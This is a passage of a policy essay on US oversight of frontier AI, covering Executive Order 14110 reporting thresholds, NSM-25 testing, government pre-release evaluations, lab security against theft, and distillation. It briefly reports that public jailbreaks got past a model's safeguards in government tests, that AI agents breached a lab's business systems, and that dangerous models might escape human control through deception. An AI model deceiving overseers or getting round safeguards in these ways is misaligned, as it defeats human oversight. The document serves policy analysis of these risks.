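In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". He defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (numerical weights) that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. His examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards to stop customers from using those abilities.

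The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws

Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Biden wanted companies to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events, and models that copy themselves, but they had nothing to report about a danger they had never tested for.

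Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out, he used the information-gathering powers in Title VII of the act but not Title I, its main power of compulsion. He claimed no right to stop a training run or delay a release. Republicans in Congress suspected that such controls would come next. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process," according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise."

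### What the computing thresholds meant

Officials could not know how dangerous a model would be before anyone had trained it, so Biden used the amount of computing as a stand-in. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the number of operations, C, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more.

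Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published the numbers. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the threshold, so one of the largest models in the world in the summer of 2024 was too small to require reporting. Biden had aimed the rule at the next generation of models.

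Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes, a thousand times lower than for other models. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but a small one could still help someone design a pathogen.

The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center with fast connections between the machines. The two main thresholds fit together, since at full speed such a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for a model in

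10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic. A cluster of that size needed roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard choice for training at the time, computing at the usual 16-bit precision.

Counting operations suits a reporting rule because a company can calculate the number before it starts training. But the count measures the computing used in training, which is a weak guide to how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, a company can get the same abilities with fewer operations. Some newer models, including OpenAI's o1, also improve by working for longer on each answer, and the count leaves out that computing. Biden allowed for such changes by telling Commerce to revise the thresholds regularly.

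### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent reporting system in a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, about any above-threshold training run or cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to supply any missing answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with no more above-threshold projects would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

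The bureau also revised its definitions. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations; a company that counted them as one could have halved its total. It dropped the condition that all of a cluster's machines be in a single data center, and raised the minimum speed of the connections between them.

The reporting scheme was small by the standards of federal regulation. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Under the Defense Production Act, the bureau would have to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defense.

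### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Opponents mostly accepted that the government might want this information, but argued that Congress had never given the president the power to collect it. Twenty states, led by Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of military materials, but not supervise the development of a new technology.

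In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, the lawyer Mehra (2025) argued the point from the act's text and history. Congress wrote the act to ensure that the country had enough goods for its defense. Truman and Eisenhower used it for strategic minerals and military contracts, and Trump used it to get ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra thought Biden was using it for dangers that had not yet appeared, and for problems such as fraud and lost jobs that have little to do with defense. She also criticized Trump for using the act to keep meat-processing plants open.

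Representative Jay Obernolte raised a similar objection with Raimondo at a hearing in June 2024, saying that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that defense now depends on technologies such as AI, chips, satellites and drones, as well as on tanks and missiles. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the rule, reasonably replies that the country had no shortage of AI for the government to fix.

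Commerce had a better argument than the one Raimondo gave. The act lets the president obtain information "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base," and the bureau had used this power for years to survey other industries. It reasoned that makers of weapons, sensors and security software would soon build frontier models into their products, so the government needed to know whether enough good models would be available, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

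That argument works well for a survey, but it is harder to apply to a permanent duty to report every quarter on experiments with self-copying software. Lawfare also published an analysis that called Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act and argued that using it to govern frontier models went beyond the marginal role Congress had intended. By contrast, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Defense Production Act among the most promising of the government's existing powers, but it concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need a new law.

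No court settled the question. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not yet finished its rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but companies no longer had a standing duty to tell the federal government about a large training run before starting it.

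### From promises to agreements

Before the reporting rules, the White House announced in July 2023 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates industry standards, says the commitments included internal and external security testing before release and sharing information with governments and others. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the commitments were not binding and applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time.

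A company could keep its promise of external testing by hiring outside experts it had chosen. Government evaluators needed a separate arrangement, and no office existed to make one until the administration founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST in November 2023. The institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

Under these agreements, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its staff would study the models' abilities and risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The agreements allowed officials to test the models themselves, rather than only read the companies' accounts of their own tests, as they would have under the reporting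 rule.

### The memorandum's instructions on testing

Biden built on those agreements in NSM-25, which he signed in October 2024, but did not make them compulsory. In section 3.3, he made AISI the main point of contact between AI developers and the government and gave it 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to "pursue" voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The task was "subject to private sector cooperation," so the institute could have complied by asking, even if every company had refused.

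The testers were to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the making of other models that could do these things. Before release, they would tell the developer and the White House what they found. If an agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would pass on the finding and any recommendations, but Biden gave nobody the power to make the developer act on them.

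He kept the most sensitive tests away from AISI, whose own work was unclassified:

| Body | Subject | Task and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | Pursue tests of two models within 180 days |
| NSA | Offensive cyber abilities | Be able to run fast classified tests within 120 days |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Build a way to test within 120 days, and make first use of it within 180 |

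The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, also had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. The 30 days started only once the NNSA had a copy it could use at the right level of classification. This put pressure on the government but not on companies, which had no deadline for providing a copy.

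These rules and tests dealt with risks from models in general. Agencies that wanted to buy a model had to test separately whether it suited their own work.

### The first published tests

AISI and its British counterpart published their first joint test results, for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. The testing was over before Biden signed the memorandum, since Anthropic had released the model two days earlier, on 22 October.

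NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four methods. The testers asked the model questions and had another model grade most of the answers. They gave it software tools and let it attempt longer tasks step by step. A scientific expert watched it work, and other specialists tried to get it to answer requests it should refuse. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared the results with those of the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

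| Test | Tester | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% solved | 29% |
| Improving another AI model | US | 57% of the best human improvement | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. The new model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5 percent), while the model it was compared with solved 14 (35 percent). NIST warned that small differences might be within the margin of error.

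The American testers found that the model did about as well as the others on multiple-choice questions about biology research, and usually much worse than human experts. When they gave it access to specialist biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. Testers who leave out the tools a determined user would add will therefore underestimate a model. The British institute chose not to publish its biology results.

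The worst results were for safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked on the version they tested. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that other AI systems had the same weakness. Anthropic received the findings and then released the model. This broke no rule, since the institutes had no pass mark and presented their figures only as comparisons.

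NIST called the findings preliminary and said more time and money could have led to broader conclusions. The testers had access to the model for only a limited time before its release.

The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows the clearest change in hacking, where o1 solved 45 percent of the same 40 public challenges, against 35 percent for the best earlier model. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had. In most other areas it did about as well as its predecessors. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's safety report, mentions that the governments had tested "a version" of the model but omits what they found.

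The tests were competent by the standards of 2024 and gave officials first-hand knowledge of two important models. They also showed how much the time available limits what testers can learn. A few weeks is enough to run a fixed set of challenges, but an expert may need much longer to find out what a model can do with the right tools and patient prompting.

### The nuclear case

In most subjects, testers can check a model's answers using public knowledge. A hacking challenge has a known solution, and a biologist outside government can judge an answer about a virus. But the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, so a lab cannot tell whether its model has put together a real secret from public facts. Its employees might break the law by trying to find out.

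Anthropic and the NNSA began working on this in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a top-secret computer system, where NNSA specialists could question it about weapons without revealing the right answers to the company. The memorandum made such tests a standing task for the Energy Department.

The specialists' findings were hard to use outside that system, because the NNSA could not share the secrets with Anthropic and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list, which it could share, of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that reads conversations and flags the dangerous ones. To test it, Anthropic generated several hundred artificial prompts, compared the classifier's decisions with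 the correct labels, and made corrections.

Anthropic announced the result in August 2025. It gave the classifier's accuracy as 96 percent in preliminary tests, and said that it had caught 94.8 percent of the questions about weapons and had flagged none of the harmless ones. If these figures come from the same test, they also reveal what was in it. Let *w* be the share of test prompts that were dangerous. The only errors were the 5.2 percent of dangerous prompts that the classifier missed, so

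accuracy = 1 − 0.052 × *w*

An accuracy of 96 percent implies that about 77 percent of the test prompts were dangerous, but in real life nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student, a patient, an engineer or somebody following the news.

The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds for the same reason. If the test had 100 harmless prompts and the classifier flagged none, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 percent by a standard statistical rule of thumb, or up to 30,000 mistakes in a million harmless conversations. The classifier did make such mistakes on real traffic. When events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some of those conversations, and Anthropic needed a further check to sort them out. It also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

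Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in Wired in October 2025 that Claude's failure to produce sensitive nuclear material would not prove that the NNSA's questions had been thorough if Anthropic had never trained the model on such material. Outsiders cannot judge how thorough the questions were because the questions and answers are classified.

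Even so, this is the best example of cooperation between a lab and the government during these years. It worked because each had something the other needed and could not easily get elsewhere. The government had similar advantages in some cyber work, where the NSA has unpublished expertise. It had fewer in biology, and hardly any in judging whether a model might deceive its makers, which the labs had studied more closely than any agency.

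### What the companies could still withhold

The reporting rule and the voluntary tests applied at different stages. Under Biden's order, a company would have told the government about a large model months before it existed. The testing agreements gave testers access before public release, which might come long after training had finished. In between, a lab could use a powerful model for its own research, or sell access to a few customers, without showing it to the government, and testers might never see a model that wasn't released to the public.

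Access also varied by company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, though Google and Meta were also training some of the world's largest models. The two that signed could later decide how long testers had and whether they received the final version or an earlier one, and either company could have withdrawn. Because AISI needed the companies' goodwill to test their future models, it had an incentive to soften its findings about current ones, though no evidence has emerged that it did.

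In some ways cooperation produced more than compulsion would have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers examined several versions of the company's defenses against jailbreaks, for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the defenses. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting the relationship as a success. But a quarterly questionnaire with a 30-day deadline seems very unlikely to have led to the same repairs, because engineers find such flaws by trying something, talking to the people who built the system, and trying again.

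A stronger government could have used both reports and tests. It would have learned from the reports which models were coming and which ones to ask for, and its testers could have checked whether the reports were true. After January 2025, the US government had the testers but not the reports. It could learn a great deal about models that companies chose to show it, but had no dependable way to find out whether others existed.

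### From AISI to CAISSI

The government also needed an office that could use the access it was given, but it never spent much on one. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in 2024. In November 2026, AISI's successor was still getting $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

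The staff was small as well. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became AISI's first director in February 2024. In April Raimondo named five other senior staff members, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. The Associated Press described the office as "tiny" in 2026 and reported that more people had left.

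In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" and complaining that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained the industry's point of contact for voluntary testing and still looked for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also wanted it to examine foreign systems, and that September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company publishes its models' weights, so American officials could study a Chinese rival's models more freely than those of most leading American labs.

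By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump began using "super intelligence" for AI in general. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies it tested, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

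Control was meanwhile moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October, relays a report by the news site The Information that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the center had a part in the administration's new voluntary arrangements for testing frontier models before release, so its results mattered more to the White House than in 2024.

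On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might change or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

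Both could happen. A company is less likely to ignore a warning from the president's staff, and AISI's 2024 warnings about jailbreaks lacked that authority. But AISI made those warnings public within weeks. The center stopped publishing before October, so the move cannot be the reason, though Kratsios and Cairncross may have been helping to run the center by then. Until it publishes again, people outside the government cannot tell whether the tests are finding serious problems or whether anyone acts on them.

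## Protecting private AI laboratories from foreign spies

Biden's officials believed that private development made it easier for foreign intelligence services to steal AI labs' secrets. A secret weapons program vets its staff, uses classified networks and limits publication, whereas each frontier lab sets its own rules. A foreign service might learn more about a lab's unreleased models than the government's own testers, who need the lab's permission to examine them.

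In their Foreign Affairs essay, Buchanan and Collins argued that the technical shortcuts labs discover while training models were "likely far less well defended than the core secrets of past eras," simply because the government had played so little part in developing them. They gave no evidence about any particular lab. Buchanan was advising Anthropic by then, and the company stood to gain from the government help the essay proposed.

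The older programs leaked too. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, a New Yorker, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Clearances and guarded laboratories made spying harder, but the Soviet Union still obtained the bomb's design.

### What a thief could use

Model weights are the obvious target, but Buchanan and Collins argue that training shortcuts are worth stealing too. These shortcuts let a lab get more out of each chip, and China is short of advanced chips.

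The think tank RAND calls such shortcuts "algorithmic insights." Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, offer a rough measure of their value. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are *t* months behind needs more computing by a factor of

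2^(*t*/8)

A country whose methods are one year behind therefore needs about 2.8 times as much computing, and one two years behind needs eight times as much. Stealing the methods could close the gap without buying more chips. The formula probably overstates the value of theft, because much of the past improvement came from published research that rivals could read for free. A thief also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model with the stolen methods, whereas stolen weights need only computers to run them.

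But a good method keeps its value for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback, the technique that made chatbots much more useful. Anyone who stole it before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have improved every model they trained afterward.

Methods are also harder to guard than model weights. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta gives away, fill about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. A secret model of that size would be awkward to smuggle out. If a data center's outgoing connection carried only one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take more than nine days, and guards might notice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommended work on physical limits of this kind. Such limits would not stop an engineer from explaining an idea in a few sentences.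 Experts at a later RAND workshop warned that some of the most important ideas in AI were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### What Biden ordered

In section 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take the results of American AI work and use them for their own security. Rivals had gone after American science before through joint research, investments, insiders and hacking. He gave these orders:

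- **Within 90 days**, the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, had to review the country's intelligence priorities. They were to recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign threats to AI and chip companies.
- **Within 180 days**, the same intelligence office had to work with other agencies to find the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.
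- **With no deadline**, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to private knowledge about building powerful AI. Biden specifically mentioned training techniques and improved algorithms, as well as the "critical technical artifacts" that include weights.

Agencies use intelligence priorities to decide where to assign their people. According to CSIS, Sullivan said the change would mean "more resources and more personnel" for countering theft and sabotage. CSIS analysts saw little sense in spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models that China could steal cheaply. As a warning, they cited a breach reported in 2022, in which criminals stole chip designs from Nvidia and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

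The investment reviews dealt with a legal way of getting secrets. A foreign investor in a start-up may get a board seat or regular meetings with its engineers, and so learn its methods. The committee can attach conditions to such a deal, and the president can block it. But the committee has no say over whom a lab hires or who pays to use its models.

Biden also told several agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems and how to protect against them, as R Street, a free-market think tank, noted at the time. These measures offered the labs help and information, but Biden set no minimum security standard, so a lab could ignore the guidance without breaking any rule. The reporting rules that Trump revoked would at least have shown officials how each lab guarded its weights.

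The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office. Intelligence priorities are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell what became of the review. Late that year, Buchanan and Collins complained that Trump had made little progress on many of the memorandum's provisions and had pushed out some of the career experts needed to implement them. They wanted the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet foreign recruits and advise on security. They also went further than Biden by proposing that companies doing national security work be required to meet strict standards like those for other defense contractors.

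### How well the labs protect themselves

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs. It defined five security levels according to the attackers a lab could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the scale to methods, adding further precautions to those for weights:

| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop | Examples of added precautions for methods |
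|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion alarms on important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | Monitoring staff behavior, banning personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, review of publications |
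| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The lower levels resemble good practice at any careful company, while level 5 looks much more like Los Alamos. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that labs could take some of the precautions at levels 4 and 5 without government help. Most of their experts from the intelligence world thought the soundproof rooms and shielded buildings of the highest levels were essential against a foreign state, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they justified the cost.

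In 2024 RAND found that frontier labs had not fully adopted even some urgent precautions, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Most of these precautions would take about a year to adopt. RAND wrote that protecting a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible," and that the necessary technology might take five years to develop. Disconnecting the model would be safer, but labs sell access to their models over the internet.

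Labs generally do not publish their level on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were between levels 2 and 3, and that a few might be starting on level 4. If so, a typical lab can keep out opportunistic hackers, may struggle to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and probably could not stop a determined intelligence service.

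Anthropic has been unusually open about its plans, but they have become less binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of its old commitments, including one tied to one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic still applies its existing protections to all its models and now requires defenses against insiders, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It mentions level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it thinks should guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

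Anthropic's reasoning supports the officials' case. A lab that spends heavily on security bears the cost and delay itself, while much of the benefit goes to the country. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe would call this an externality, which is a standard reason for a government to set a common rule. Engineers are still working out the technical details such a rule would need for the highest security level. A first draft of a standard for AI data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

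### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, an employee took chip and software secrets rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and moved more than 500 of them to a personal account over the next year, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips, the connections between them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. A Chinese technology company had offered him a senior job, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models.

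In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the other seven, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

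In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities, as IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports. Ding was appealing his conviction by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Before the trial, Buchanan and Collins cited his indictment as an example of foreign intelligence services trying to steal American AI. After the judge's ruling, it is better evidence of a more ordinary danger, an ambitious employee who wants to start a company. Government vetting might still have helped, since investigators ask about foreign business ties both before and after they grant a clearance. If an engineer could carry out a "feeble" theft for a year at Google, one of the richest companies in the world, a younger lab with less money and fewer guards has reason to worry about a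 more skillful theft.

### The incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Later that month, news emerged that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, had got into Anthropic's business systems. They used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and entered through another company's software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached some information about sales, staff and computer systems, including pay details, meeting notes and employee messages. Anthropic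 said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. The researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking its rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed the usual standards for security research.

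The companies' assurances about weights matter because stolen weights would have been the worst outcome. Those assurances are less comforting when it comes to methods, which people discuss in meetings and messages. No public evidence shows that anyone lost a valuable training secret in either incident. However, while a lab can check its records to see whether somebody copied an enormous file, it may never find out what a listener learned from a conversation.

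### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or seeing its weights. In distillation, engineers ask a strong model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers. The new model may not match the original in everything, but the engineers save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters'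 *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Clearances and isolated networks would do little to stop distillation, because a company can distill a model while using it as an ordinary customer would. The atomic bomb is no guide, since customers could never buy access to it. A lab can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but it sees only its own customers. The government can compare reports from several labs with its own intelligence, so its information may be more useful against distillation than a security standard.

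### Foreign-born researchers and open science

Stricter security could exclude foreign researchers and so weaken the American lead in AI that it is meant to protect. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of AI research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If it required clearances for work on frontier models, whether at private labs or in a secured national project, many of the best researchers would have to wait for citizenship, move to less important work or leave.

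Secrecy also slows research among people who stay. At RAND's level 4, reviewers might have stopped Google from publishing the transformer in 2017, before OpenAI built its GPT models on it. At level 5, researchers could not move freely between secret projects to combine what they had learned. Labs have already become much more secretive for commercial reasons, so a government rule would reduce openness less now than in 2017, but it would still make it harder for researchers at different labs to check one another's work.

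The officials wanted to attract foreign talent as well as guard against foreign spies. In section 3.1 of the memorandum, Biden called it a "national security priority" to help skilled foreigners enter and work in the country. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every legal means to bring in AI experts quickly, with appropriate vetting. He also gave officials 90 days to explore faster visa processing for people who worked with sensitive technologies, and narrower criteria for sending their applications to extra security checks.

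This is a good answer for the measures Biden ordered, since none of them stopped a lab from hiring a foreigner. It would be a poor answer if the government later required security clearances, because a visa does not include one. The government could make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the building of the first nuclear reactor in 1942, but exempting most of an industry's leading researchers would be much harder.

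The plan also depended on future presidents supporting both parts. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States.

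## Orders to security agencies to buy, hire and build

Guarding the labs' secrets would do little for American security if federal agencies hardly used the models. In NSM-25, Biden therefore told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to change how they bought technology, whom they hired and what computers they built. He wanted to increase state capacity, meaning the staff, money, computers, knowledge and procedures a government needs to carry out its decisions. By 2026 the Pentagon had deals to run frontier models from several companies on its classified networks, but the government had lost some of the people best able to judge those models.

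### Losing with the better technology

Behind these orders was the worry that the country would have the best team but leave it off the field, which Sullivan (2024) raised in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (APNSA is short for his formal title). DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* quotes him as saying at the same event that the country had the best "latent capability" in the world, but that "entrepreneurial people" in the armed services had until then been turning it into something useful "in a patchwork way."

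The history of the tank supports Buchanan's comparison more strongly than he suggested. When Germany attacked in May 1940, France had more tanks, many of them with thicker armor and heavier guns. But most German tanks had radios, and German commanders grouped them in divisions that could move fast on their own. France had bought tanks without reorganizing its army around them. By that standard, an agency that buys chatbot access for every employee has barely started to adopt AI.

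Chhabra gave the same warning in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (July 2025), and added that getting the rest of the world to use American models would not make up for slow adoption at home. Anthropic wanted to sell models to the armed forces, but he and Buchanan had already held this view when they were in government.

The officials' comparison with China is less certain. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that bureaucracy, Congress and the biggest defense contractors were holding the Pentagon back, and that China's military was "better situated" to adopt AI quickly. He also described China's policy of civil-military fusion, under which technology companies have deep ties to the armed forces, to explain why the United States could not sell China chips for civilian use only. He gave no evidence that the policy had given Chinese soldiers better AI.

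Buchanan was more cautious. He told ChinaTalk that cooperation between companies and the state was supposed to be easier in China, but that he would "love to know the degree to which that's true in practice." Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese defense experts' writings in 2024 and found that the experts worried about poor data, weak networks and untrustworthy systems, much as Americans do. Slow adoption is a danger even if China is slow too, because an agency that is years behind its own country's companies is wasting an advantage.

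### A schedule for the next president

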